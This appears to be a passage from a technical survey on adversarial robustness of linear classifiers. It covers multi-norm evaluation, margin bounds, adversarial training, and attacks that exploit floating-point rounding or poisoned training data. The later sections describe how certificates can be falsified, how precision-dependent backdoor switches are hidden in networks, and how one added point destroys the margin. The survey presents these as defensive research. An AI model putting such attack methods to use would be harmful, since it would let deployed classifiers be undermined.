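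In 2021, Faghri and colleagues tried the attack on existing CIFAR-10 networks. One had standard training, ten had adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks, eight had it against ℓ2 attacks, and six had training on corrupted images. The team built the Fourier step into Auto-PGD, with two different loss functions, 20 iterations and no restarts. They raised ε from 0 to 8/255 in steps of 0.5/255 and recorded the largest value at which accuracy was at most one percentage point below its clean level. (The appendix prints the range as multiplied by 255, evidently a slip for division.)

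Some of the networks trained on corrupted images did about as well as the adversarially trained ones. At ε = 20/255, which is still a small change to the eye, all of the networks had almost no accuracy. Attacks limited to high frequencies succeeded with smaller perturbations than attacks limited to low frequencies. This fits the later finding by Ma and colleagues that networks trained with different optimisers differ in their robustness to high-frequency noise.

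None of this tests Corollary 2, because the networks were nonlinear and most were adversarially trained. With only 20 iterations and no restarts, the attack may also have missed smaller perturbations, so the recorded values could be too high. The experiment does show that defences tuned to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks can fail against a perturbation set that their designers did not consider.

### Reporting results in several norms

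Scionis and colleagues provide much broader evidence of this kind. They attacked 30 published defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms and also under ℓ0, which counts the changed features. These defences rely on adversarial training instead of an optimiser's bias, but they too favour particular norms. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 models under the largest set of attacks, with robust accuracy in per cent:

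| Norm used in training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 | Highest possible if the attacker picks the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 66.7 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| ℓ2 | 44.0 | 77.1 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| ℓ1 | 35.7 | 62.2 | 51.7 | 35.7 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 36.0 | 58.9 | 40.3 | 36.0 |

The first model had the best overall ℓ∞ result of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences, but its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks was 7.8%. The models also differ in other ways, so the table does not prove that ℓ2 training is the best compromise.

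The last column gives only an upper limit on union accuracy, the share of inputs that withstand every type of attack. Union accuracy is the measure that matters when the attacker may choose the norm. *S2O* (2026) points out that it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy for a single norm. It can be lower, because different attacks may succeed on different inputs. If ℓ1 attacks succeed on inputs 1 to 3 out of ten and ℓ∞ attacks succeed on inputs 3 to 6, the separate accuracies are 70% and 60%, but union accuracy is 40%. A tester therefore has to record the outcome for each input, not only the averages.

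For a two-class linear model without limits on its inputs, an attack with budget ε lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖∗ at every input, so the attacker always picks the norm with the largest ε‖w‖∗. Suppose an attacker can use an ℓ1 budget of 5, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 or an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 against the sign gradient descent model above. These lower the score by 5, 5.0 and 15.2 respectively, so ℓ∞ is the best choice for every input, and union accuracy equals ℓ∞ accuracy.

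Union accuracy means little unless the report also states how the tester chose each ε. *S2O* gives results at two sets of limits. The first allows 12 for ℓ1, 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. The second keeps the ℓ1 limit but raises ℓ∞ to 8/255 and ℓ2 to 1.5. Because the second set allows every perturbation in the first and many more, results from the two are not comparable. Ideally, the tester would base each ε on what an attacker could do in the application. If the tester uses the customary values instead, the report should say so.

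Testing at a single ε per norm can also mislead. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They recommend reporting robust accuracy over the whole range of ε. For a linear model, the signed radii directly give robust accuracy at every ε.

A robustness report should therefore list every norm the tester tried, including those in which the model did badly. It should give the reason for each choice of ε, the accuracy in each norm and the union accuracy. If a claim is based on an optimiser's bias, the report should also give the margin in each norm as a share of the largest possible margin in that norm, as calculated for the three optimisers.

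Testing under a second norm can also show that the first attack's search was weak. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained with reinforcement learning withstood ℓ2 attacks better than conventionally trained ones. Most of this advantage disappeared under an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 8/255, where accuracy was 15.8% with reinforcement learning and 13.4% with conventional training. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning disrupting the gradient information that ℓ2 attacks need, whereas ℓ∞ attacks use only the signs of the gradient. If so, part of the ℓ2 advantage may be gradient masking, which a stronger ℓ2 search could overcome.

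### What a failure outside the claimed set refutes

Suppose a developer claims that the sign gradient descent model classifies v and −v correctly under every perturbation with an ℓ1 norm below 11. The attack that lowers each feature of v by 0.11 has an ℓ1 norm of 101 × 0.11 = 11.11, so it does not refute this claim or Corollary 1.

The attack does refute broader statements, such as "the model is robust to adversarial perturbations" or "no change of 0.11 per feature can alter the prediction". If real attackers can shift every feature slightly, as they can with pixel values, a guarantee against ℓ1 attacks gives users little protection, even if it is true.

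A tester should also measure every successful perturbation in the claimed norm, because an attack designed for another norm can still find a perturbation inside the claimed set. For example, if an ℓ∞ attack succeeded at v with ε = 0.10, its perturbation would have an ℓ1 norm of at most 10.1, which is inside the claimed set, so the attack would refute the claim.

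## Measuring robustness on unseen inputs

Corollary 1 and the margin ratio concern the training points, but attackers perturb new inputs. A linear model can tolerate large perturbations on every training point and still fail on most new inputs under much smaller perturbations.

### A margin that new inputs do not share

In this example, the n training inputs are drawn from N(0, I_d), so each of the d features is an independent standard normal number. Each input's label is the sign of w\*·x, where w\* is a random weight vector of length 1. The number of features d is 32 times n, for example 3,200 features and 100 points. This was the largest ratio in the 2021 experiments by Faghri and colleagues, which used the same kind of data. We assume that gradient descent has reached the separator with the largest ℓ2 margin.

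1. **The training margin is about 5.7.** Each vector yᵢxᵢ has a length of about √d, and any two of them are nearly at right angles. If the weights are the sum of these vectors, every training point gets a score of about d, almost all of it from its own term. The sum has a length of about √(nd), so the margin is d/√(nd) = √(d/n), or 5.7. The average of the vectors has the same length, √(d/n), and no margin can exceed it, so the sum points almost exactly in the maximum-margin direction.
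2. **About 38% of new inputs lie within 0.5 of the boundary.** For any fixed weights, w·x/‖w‖₂ is a standard normal number when x is a new input. Its absolute value is the distance to the boundary, and it is below 0.5 with probability 0.383. This holds for every linear boundary through the origin, including the true one.
3. **The classifier is right on about 54.5% of new inputs.** The component of yᵢxᵢ along w\* is |w\*·xᵢ|, which averages √(2/π), or 0.80. The sum therefore has a component of 0.80n along w\* and a random part of length √(nd). The ratio of the two is 0.80/5.7 = 0.14, so the learned direction is 82 degrees away from w\*. A new input gets the wrong label when it falls between the two boundaries, which happens with probability 82/180, or 45.5%.

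Under ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5, the classifier gets 35% of new inputs right. A further 38% are close enough to the boundary for the attacker to change the answer, and the remaining 27% get a stable but wrong answer. On the training points, the same classifier withstands perturbations 11 times as large.

The training points are far from the boundary only because each one contributed to the weights. More data reduces this effect. With four times as many training points, the margin falls to about 2.8, but accuracy on new inputs rises to 59%. Training margins are therefore not a comparable measure of quality when the datasets differ in size.

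*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) derives the exact limiting test error as the numbers of features and training points grow with any fixed ratio between them. How this error changes with the ratio depends on the true weights and on the correlations between features.

Even the true rule has a robust accuracy of only 62% at ε = 0.5, because a perturbation of that size can move 38% of inputs across the true boundary. Crossing the boundary changes the correct label, so it is debatable whether the attack has fooled the classifier. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) points out that most earlier analyses count all perturbations alike, and derives formulas for those that preserve the true label. If the attacker may only move inputs parallel to the true boundary, the true rule's robust accuracy is 100%,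 but the learned classifier's is still 35%. A report should state whether its robust accuracy counts all perturbations or only those that preserve the true label.

### Robust accuracy needs more data

A model can also be accurate on new inputs without being robust on them. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a result about data in which every input is y·θ plus Gaussian noise, for a fixed vector θ. On such data, robust generalisation under ℓ∞ attacks requires about √d/log d times as many training points as ordinary generalisation, whatever the learning algorithm.

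Suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ is 1, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 5. The weights are the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ.

With a single training point, the score of a new input averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. However, noise in the weights raises their ℓ1 norm to about 40,700, so an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 lowers every score by about 20,350 and almost always succeeds. With ten training points, the noise partly cancels and the ℓ1 norm falls to about 15,100. The same attack then lowers the score by about 7,500, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

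Noise in the weights reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly, because the errors from different features mostly cancel when summed to give the score. But the attacker chooses the sign of each feature's change so that their effects on the score all add up.

### Bounds from the margin

*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, by Tsilivis, Frank, Srebro and Kempe, gives an upper bound on robust test error that shows how the norm, the number of features and sparsity interact. It assumes that some weight vector w\* labels every possible input correctly under attack. The proof also needs w\* to be scaled so that the worst-case score is at least 1. For ℓ∞ attacks and n training points, the bound has the following form, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set:

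robust test error ≤ (2/√n) · (A + εB) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

A and B depend on the norm that the training method keeps small:

- For the ℓ1 norm, A is ‖w\*‖₁ times the largest absolute feature value times √(2 ln 2d), and B is ‖w\*‖₁.
- For the ℓ2 norm, A is ‖w\*‖₂ times the length of the longest input, and B is ‖w\*‖₂ times √d.

(The main text prints the factor 2/√n as 1/(2√n), but the proof in the appendix supports only the larger value.)

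The bound comes from measuring how well a class of models can fit random labels, since a class that fits them easily can also memorise the training set. An ℓ∞ attack moves the score by ε‖w‖₁. If training limits only the ℓ2 norm of the weights, their ℓ1 norm can be up to √d times as large, which explains the √d in B. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, that factor is 1.

Take 10,000 training points with 512 features, each equal to +1 or −1, and let the first feature determine the label. With δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

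| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small ℓ1 norm | 12% | 21% |
| Small ℓ2 norm | 49% | 140% |

A bound above 100% is uninformative, so this argument cannot show whether the ℓ2 solution is good or bad.

The result concerns classifiers with the largest worst-case score for a given norm of the weights. Both adversarial training and coordinate descent with standard training approach such a classifier. Coordinate descent does so because its solution is the same for every feasible ε against ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 row therefore also applies to the limit in Corollary 1.

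A small ℓ1 norm is not always the better choice against ℓ∞ attacks. Tsilivis and colleagues compare how the bounds grow when the true rule or the inputs are sparse, meaning that only k of the d entries are nonzero. Apart from constants and the common factor 1/√n, they find:

| True rule | Inputs | Small ℓ1 norm | Small ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
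| Dense | Sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

When the rule and the inputs are both sparse, the two bounds are similar without an attack, but an attack adds a term that grows with √d only in the ℓ2 bound. When the rule is dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 bound is smaller even under attack. So the norm that gives the largest margin against an attack on the training points may not generalise best.

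### Optimisers compared within adversarial training

Tsilivis and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data with 512 features and training sets of 64 to 1,024 points. They varied how sparse the rule and the inputs were, and compared gradient descent with coordinate descent.

For each dataset, they first ran coordinate descent on unmodified data to estimate ε\*, the largest ℓ∞ perturbation that a linear classifier can tolerate on the training points. They then ran adversarial training with each optimiser at several values of ε below ε\*, using the exponential loss and starting from zero. Training stopped when the loss reached 0.001 or after 200,000 steps. They computed robust accuracy exactly on 262,144 new inputs and reported the generalisation gap (accuracy on the training points minus accuracy on new inputs).

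With a dense rule and dense inputs, the optimisers had similar gaps under standard training. Under adversarial training at a quarter of ε\*, gradient descent's gap was more than 20 percentage points larger than coordinate descent's when there were few training points. The bounds had predicted similar results for this case, so they are only a rough guide. With a sparse rule and dense inputs, coordinate descent did better under standard training, and its advantage grew under adversarial training. With a dense rule and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage.

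The optimiser with better robust accuracy did not always have better accuracy on clean inputs. On dense data with ε at half of ε\*, coordinate descent generalised better on attacked inputs, but gradient descent did better on clean ones.

A third method obtained the benefit of coordinate descent by changing the model instead of the optimiser. It writes each weight as a difference of two squares, u² − v², and runs gradient descent on u and v. For a given weight, u² + v² is smallest when one square is zero, and it then equals the weight's absolute value, so a small sum of squared parameters means a small ℓ1 norm of the weights. These diagonal networks also generalised much better than ordinary gradient descent on the dense data, although theory guarantees only that they approach a stationary point.

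For neural networks, Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign gradient descent, which they used instead of coordinate descent because coordinate descent is too slow. They trained networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using full-batch updates on small subsets of MNIST. They generated the attacks with ten steps of projected gradient descent. With standard training, the two optimisers gave similar test accuracy. With adversarial training at ε = 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign gradient descent's robust accuracy on new images was higher by an average of 4.11 percentage points over three runs. It also avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on new inputs late in training while still rising on the training set.

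In a linear model, sign gradient descent is the worst match for ℓ∞ attacks, so the pairing in Corollary 1 does not hold for these networks. In the convolutional networks mentioned earlier, which learned all ten digits, gradient descent's lead grew as ε increased and the number of images decreased.

All of these comparisons under attack are between models trained adversarially with different optimisers. Tsilivis and colleagues evaluated each model at the ε used to train it, so they tested the standard-trained models only on clean inputs. Their results show that the optimiser's bias matters for robust generalisation, but they don't show that the right optimiser can replace adversarial training.

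### Why the optimisers agree at the largest ε

The advantage of coordinate descent shrank as ε approached ε\*. Tsilivis and colleagues explain this with a lemma, which follows almost directly from the definition of ε\*:

1. A classifier that keeps every training point on the right side of the boundary, or exactly on it, under perturbations of size ε\* has a margin of at least ε\*.
2. No linear classifier has a margin above ε\*.
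3. Every such classifier therefore has a margin of exactly ε\* and is maximally robust.

If only one direction has this margin, every optimiser has to find it. For smaller ε, many classifiers withstand the attack, and the optimiser's bias determines which one training finds. Adversarial training can also be described as minimising the optimiser's own norm of the weights plus λ times the dual norm of the attack, while classifying the unmodified points correctly. λ grows with ε, so the attack's dual norm comes to dominate the objective.

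If several directions tie for the largest margin, as with the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) under ℓ∞ attacks, optimisers can still reach different ones. At exactly ε\*, the worst-case score of the nearest training points is at best zero, so the loss cannot approach zero as the convergence theorem requires. In practice, a developer would choose an ε slightly below ε\*.

### When a larger training margin makes new inputs less safe

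Agreement on the maximally robust classifier is useful only if that classifier does well on new inputs. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) gives a case in which pursuing robustness on the training points lowers robust accuracy on new inputs.

Clarysse and colleagues study a model in which the first feature is y·r/2, so it determines the label exactly, and the other d − 1 features are random noise. The attacker can change only the first feature, by less than r/2, so the true label always remains recognisable. The paper calls this a directed attack. It proves that if the number of training points n is below d − 1, the robust error of gradient descent's limit solution rises strictly with the ε used in adversarial training, whatever ε the attacker uses at test time. It also proves this for small ℓ1 attacks, which also concentrate on the first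 feature.

Let γ ≈ √(d/n) be the largest ℓ2 margin that the noise features alone allow on the training points. Adversarial training at ε moves the first feature of every training point from r/2 to r/2 − ε. The maximum-margin solution then weights the first feature in proportion to r/2 − ε and a direction within the noise in proportion to γ. As ε grows, the model relies less on the true signal and more on noise that happens to separate the training points.

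With r = 12, d = 1,000 and n = 50, γ is about 4.5. Under a test attack of size 4.5, robust error on new inputs is about 2% after standard training, 16% after adversarial training with ε = 3, and 31% with ε = 4.5.

Sign gradient descent does even worse here, although Corollary 1 pairs it with ℓ1 attacks. It gives almost all 1,000 weights the same size. For a new input, the first feature contributes 6 to the score, while the noise features contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of about 31.

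| Classifier | Largest ℓ1 attack tolerated on all training points | Robust error on new inputs, ℓ1 attack of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign gradient descent | over 100 | 48% |
| Gradient descent, adversarial training at 4.5 | about 19 | 31% |
| Gradient descent, standard training | about 9 | 2% |
| First feature only (the true rule) | 6 | 0% |

The order on the training points is the reverse of the order on new inputs. Corollary 1 still holds, and sign gradient descent does find the classifier with the largest tolerance on the training points, but most of that tolerance comes from noise that new inputs do not share.

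Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in image networks. On Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto varied backgrounds, the attacker could darken or brighten the bird by up to 0.3. Adversarial training raised robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. With 20 images, it made predictions slightly more stable but increased ordinary errors by a larger amount. Motion blur gave similar results, as did black masks of 2 by 2 pixels on CIFAR-10. In the version published in 2023, Clarysse and colleagues add that adversarial training can do harm even when standard training has a test error below 10%.

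These attacks are visible and aimed at the object itself, so the result does not show that adversarial training fails against the small ℓ∞ changes that developers usually use it against.

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) study ℓ∞ attacks in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*. Their inputs are standard normal, and only the first feature determines the label. With 1,000 training points, 8,000 features and attacks of size ε = 0.1, adversarial training by gradient descent approaches the largest ℓ2 margin that remains under attack. However, stopping early or adding a moderate ℓ2 penalty gave lower robust error on new inputs. They also prove formulas that predict this benefit in the limit where the numbers of training points and features grow together.

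Donhauser and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty favours a large average margin, while a vanishing penalty favours a large minimum margin. With 1,000 standard normal inputs, the true rule has an average margin of 0.80, but its minimum margin is typically about 0.001. To move the boundary further from the nearest few points, training has to put weight on irrelevant features, each of which an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit. A model whose training stops early can therefore have a worse margin ratio and still be more robust on new inputs.

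Their results for standard training look much worse. Robust error under ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.1 was at its maximum when there were more features than training points. This follows from the formula for the worst perturbation. At 8,000 features, the ℓ1 norm of gradient descent's dense weights is about 71 times their ℓ2 norm, so the attack moves an input by 7.1 units. Distances to the boundary are standard normal in these units, so practically no input is that far away.

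This is strong evidence against standard training with gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks, but it does not test Corollary 1, which requires coordinate descent. Even on the training points, gradient descent's solution tolerates perturbations of only about 0.04, so the theory predicts that it will fail at 0.1. For ℓ2 attacks, which match gradient descent, Donhauser and colleagues expected adversarial training to give nearly the same classifier as standard training, and an ℓ2 penalty brought almost no benefit.

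### How quickly adversarial training gets there

When the optimiser and the attack match and ε is feasible, standard and adversarial training have the same limit, so the models they produce should be equally robust on new inputs. After a finite run, either model can still be more robust than the other.

The table shows how long gradient descent takes to reach 99% of the best ℓ2 margin, 0.707, on a dataset with one point at (1, 0) and eight copies of a point at (0, −1). Time is measured as the number of steps times the step size. The figures for adversarial training are approximations for very small steps. In the last column, each step is divided by the current loss.

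| ε in training | Ordinary steps | Steps divided by the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | about 10^45 | 209 |
| 0.6 | about 10^8 | about 1,300 |
| 0.7 | about 6,000 | about 18,000 |

With ordinary gradient steps, adversarial training close to the best ε is far faster than standard training, because its loss stays large until the margin exceeds ε and so the gradient does not fade. Dividing the gradient by the loss prevents fading in standard training too, and standard training is then faster. Near the best ε, the adversarial penalty for larger weights cancels about 99% of the benefit of increasing them, so the weights grow slowly. A comparison that uses only ordinary steps would therefore favour adversarial training, even though a one-line change to the standard optimiser removes that advantage.

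Feng and Paudice's *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves the general convergence rate for gradient descent against ℓ∞ attacks. If some linear classifier withstands the attack on every training point, gradient descent with any constant step size on the logistic loss converges to the direction with the largest robust ℓ2 margin. Earlier work required step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features. After t steps, the error in the direction is of order ln ln t / ln t, and a two-point example shows that this rate cannot be improved in general.

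Large steps help adversarial training less than standard training. For logistic regression on clean, separable data, a suitably large constant step size can reduce the loss to about 1/T² after T steps. Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial training has no such general rate. For any attack size below 2 and any sufficiently large T, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is above a fixed positive number, whatever the step size. If training on that dataset continues indefinitely, the loss also rises infinitely often.

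The dataset is a single point with one feature equal to 2 and an enormous number of tiny features, each smaller than the attack. The attacker can reverse the signs of the tiny features, so the best weights for them are zero. But gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, and the effects of all the overshoots add up under attack. The construction uses 1.6 billion features for T = 100, so although it rules out a universal guarantee, it doesn't show that ordinary datasets behave this way.

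### A fair comparison

To find out whether an optimiser's bias can replace adversarial training, a tester needs to compare the best version of each method on new inputs:

1. **Use the same data.** Split them once into training, validation and test sets, and give both methods the same splits. Repeat with several random splits and several training set sizes, because the findings of Clarysse and colleagues reverse as data are added.
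2. **Match the standard optimiser to the attack.** Follow the pairing in Corollary 1. Run adversarial training with the same optimiser and also with gradient descent, which is what most developers would use.
3. **Tune ε in adversarial training.** Choose the value with the best robust accuracy on the validation set at the attack size of interest. The best training ε may be smaller or larger than that size.
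4. **Tune the standard method as carefully.** Try early stopping and penalties of several strengths for both methods. Otherwise, a benefit of regularisation could look like a benefit of adversarial training.
5. **Give both methods the same total compute.** Count every run used for tuning. If adversarial training tries ten values of ε, standard training should get ten runs too, or one run that is ten times as long.
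6. **Use the exact attack for both.** Compute robust accuracy from the signed radii, so that neither method can benefit from a weak attack. Attacks generated during training should also use the exact formula.
7. **Report the uncertainty.** With 1,000 test inputs and a robust accuracy of 35%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. Since both methods face the same inputs, comparing them input by input can detect smaller differences.

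The useful values of ε in step 3 have an upper limit. For a model without an intercept under the logistic loss, the limit is the size, in the attacker's norm, of the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ over the training set. At or above this limit, the adversarial loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, so training learns nothing. On the dataset with eight copies, the limit is 0.90, compared with a best margin of 0.71.

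The tester should include values between the best margin and this limit. In this range, no classifier withstands the attack on every training point, so the weights stay finite and adversarial training no longer necessarily maximises the minimum margin. Donhauser and colleagues observed something similar in runs with 1,000 points and 500 features. Large perturbations kept the training loss from vanishing, and the resulting classifiers had lower robust error than those trained with perturbations parallel to the true boundary. If adversarial training has a real advantage over a matched optimiser in linear models, this range is a likely place to find it.

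None of the studies by Tsilivis, Donhauser, Clarysse and their colleagues compares a matched optimiser with well-tuned adversarial training on new inputs, so how the two compare remains an open question. Tsilivis and colleagues test standard-trained models only on clean inputs. Clarysse and colleagues compare standard with adversarial training, but they train with gradient descent and use attacks that do not match it. Donhauser and colleagues do the same, and their experiments with ℓ2 attacks do not compare the two kinds of training. The evidence so far shows that a mismatched optimiser can lead to very poor robustness on new inputs, and that adversarial training can make robustness worse when data are scarce.

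## Rounding errors and tampered training data

The formula for the robust radius assumes exact arithmetic, and the margin theorem takes the training set as given. An attacker can therefore exploit rounding errors or tamper with the training data even if the proofs are correct.

### How rounding inflates a radius

Computers store most numbers in floating-point format, which keeps 24 binary digits in the 32-bit version and 53 in the 64-bit version. If a result needs more digits, the computer rounds it to the nearest number it can store.

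In the earlier example with the weights (3, −4), the input (2, 0.5) has a score of 4 and an exact ℓ2 radius of 0.8. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.800000012, so the computed radius is slightly too large. A perturbation of size 0.80000001 in the worst direction is inside the computed radius, but it lowers the score to −0.00000005 and changes the prediction.

To use this gap, the attacker also needs an input that the computer can store. No 32-bit input works in this example, because the scores of 32-bit inputs near the boundary are multiples of about 0.00000012, and reaching the first negative score takes a perturbation of more than 0.80000002. With more features, far more inputs lie near the boundary, and some may fall into the gap.

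Ordinary gradient attacks move in steps that are much too coarse to find such inputs. Jin and colleagues therefore designed a search for them:

1. Find the direction that reaches the decision boundary soonest, which for a linear model and ℓ2 perturbations is directly along or against the weight vector.
2. Scale the perturbation so that its length equals the computed radius.
3. Replace each component at random by itself or by one of the two nearest floating-point numbers on either side. With 100 features, this allows about 10^70 combinations, of which the search tries 10,000.
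4. Report success if any of these perturbations changes the prediction and is no longer than the computed radius.

In the last step, rounding also affects the computed length of the perturbation, so Jin and colleagues use two definitions of success. Under the weak definition, ordinary floating-point software measures the length, so a perturbation can pass even if its true length exceeds the computed radius. Under the strong definition, an upper bound on the true length must be within the computed radius.

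They tested random linear classifiers with up to 100 features, 10,000 for each number of features. They also trained 45 support vector machines (SVMs), one for each pair of MNIST digits, and attacked about 2,000 images per pair. If a certificate is exact, no attack should succeed.

| | Weak definition | Strong definition |
|---|---|---|
| Random classifiers, level reached as features increase | about 50% | about 5% |
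| SVMs with at least one success | 44 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| Highest success rate on any SVM | 23.24% | 0.16% |

The weak rate levels off near 50% because rounding lowers the radius about as often as it raises it, and a computed radius that is too small leaves no gap to exploit. The strong rates are lower because the gap must also be large enough to cover the uncertainty in the perturbation's length. On the SVMs, a strong rate of 0.16% is about three images, and nine of the 11 affected models had a rate of 0.05%, or about one image.

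For models like these, the violations have almost no practical importance. One image had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255, and the successful perturbation had a length of 333.6087764918924, a difference of one in the thirteenth decimal place. The violation shows that the software's output is not a proof of robustness at the exact radius printed, but it would not affect a claim of robustness up to 333.

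### Why a small safety margin is not enough

Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not fix the problem, because rounding errors have no fixed size. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with weights of 3.3 × 10^(−9) and feature values of 3.3 × 10^9, and the error in its radius grew to about 1,000 as they added features. The radius in this example is above 10^16, so the relative error is tiny.

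Subtracting a fixed percentage does not work in general either. Suppose the three terms of a score are 100,000,000, 5 and −100,000,000. Near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the computer rounds the sum of the first two terms to 100,000,008. After adding the third, it gets 8 instead of 5, so the radius is 60% too large.

Interval arithmetic gives bounds that widen as the rounding error grows. It replaces every number with a lower and an upper bound, and after each operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. The true result always lies between them, so the lower bound on the radius is safe to report. For the radius of 0.8, the 32-bit bounds are about 0.79999995 and 0.80000001. For the score with three terms, the bounds are 0 and 8, so the method certifies nothing. When Jin and colleagues computed the radii of their random classifiers this way,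 their search's success rate fell to zero under both definitions.

### Rounding in the deployed model

Even a correct radius is guaranteed only for a classifier that uses exact arithmetic, and the deployed classifier rounds its scores. If an attacker lowers the middle term in the example from 5 to 3, the true score is 3, which is still positive, but the computer rounds 100,000,003 down to 100,000,000 and returns 0. A program that adds the two large terms first would return 3.

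The order and precision of the operations therefore both matter. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that interval arithmetic can miss a deployed model's output if the two add numbers in different orders. With the terms 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 5, interval arithmetic gives exactly 5, but a model that uses the original order gets 8.

Szász and colleagues also showed how a malicious developer could use this. They hid sums in MNIST networks. The result of each sum depends on the computing environment and can switch the network to wrong answers. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed a hidden switch when it was triggered by a precision other than the verifier's own.

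Naturally trained models are much less of a concern. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that uses exact fractions to avoid rounding in its own calculations, though the networks themselves still ran in 32-bit arithmetic. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) had introduced this certifier after finding that rounding could make an older one compute a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a model with tiny weights, as if no perturbation could change the output. On three image networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found none.

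Murray then tampered with the weights, using the same kind of cancellation as in the three-term example. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. This left the certificates unchanged and lowered accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew about a million times larger, and 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had false certificates at a radius of 0.3. With similar changes, the share of refuted certificates was 2.5% on Fashion MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss false certificates.

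Murray's repair subtracts a bound on the rounding error anywhere within the radius before it issues a certificate. On the untampered MNIST network, the share of test images both certified and correctly classified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when higher-precision measurements tightened the bound. In 64-bit arithmetic, the repair removed no certificates on any model.

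For a linear model from a trusted developer, it is normally enough to use 64-bit arithmetic and claim an ε slightly below the computed radius. If someone else supplied the weights, the tester should bound the rounding errors explicitly, using the precision and order of operations of the deployed program.

### One added training point

The second attacker acts before training. Poisoning means adding or changing training data in order to harm the model that results.

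Suppose a model without an intercept is trained on two points, (2, 0) with label +1 and (−2, 0) with label −1. The smallest weights that give both points a score of at least 1 are (1/2, 0), and the ℓ2 margin is 2. The attacker adds the point (0, 0.1) with label +1. To give this point a score of 1, the second weight must rise from 0 to 10. The weights (1/2, 10) have an ℓ2 norm of 10.01, so the margin falls to about 0.1.

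The added point does not look suspicious. It lies between the other two, and the original classifier gives it a score of exactly zero, so its label does not contradict that classifier. The predictions at the two original points stay the same, but they now hold only for perturbations smaller than 0.1. The original classifier ignored the second feature, but raising it by 0.11 at (−2, 0) now lifts the score from −1 to 0.1 and changes the prediction.

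Coordinate descent is just as vulnerable, and its ℓ∞ margin falls from 2 to 0.095. Sign gradient descent starting from zero keeps the two weights equal, so the original points are still classified correctly under any ℓ1 perturbation smaller than 2. But the added point lies only 0.1 from the boundary, which reduces the margin to that distance.

The full damage appears only after gradient descent has run for a long time. The table assumes the exponential loss, very small steps and starting weights of zero. Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

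| Time | ℓ2 radius at (2, 0), clean data | ℓ2 radius at (2, 0), with the added point |
|---|---|---|
| 10^2 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 10^4 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 10^8 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.10 |

The closer training comes to the maximally robust classifier for the poisoned data, the less robust the original points become.

### Why single points have so much influence

The margin is a minimum over the training points, so one point can determine it. Without an intercept, the margin cannot exceed the size of the smallest training input (0.1 here), however many clean points there are.

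The maximum-margin weight vector for ℓ2 attacks is a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient with no upper limit. In the example, the added point has a coefficient of 100, while the coefficients of the two clean points add up to 0.25. Adding a million more copies of the clean points would only spread the same 0.25 over more points.

A soft-margin SVM, which lets some points violate the margin in exchange for smaller weights, limits this influence by capping every coefficient at a constant C. With C = 1, the added point at (0, 0.1) changes the weights only to (1/2, 0.1), and the original points still tolerate 1.96. No single point on that axis does more damage than (0, 1), which lowers the tolerance to 0.89. At C = 100, the point at (0, 0.1) has its full effect. Raising C is equivalent to shrinking the penalty on the weights, so the vanishing penalty in Corollary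 3 also removes the protection.

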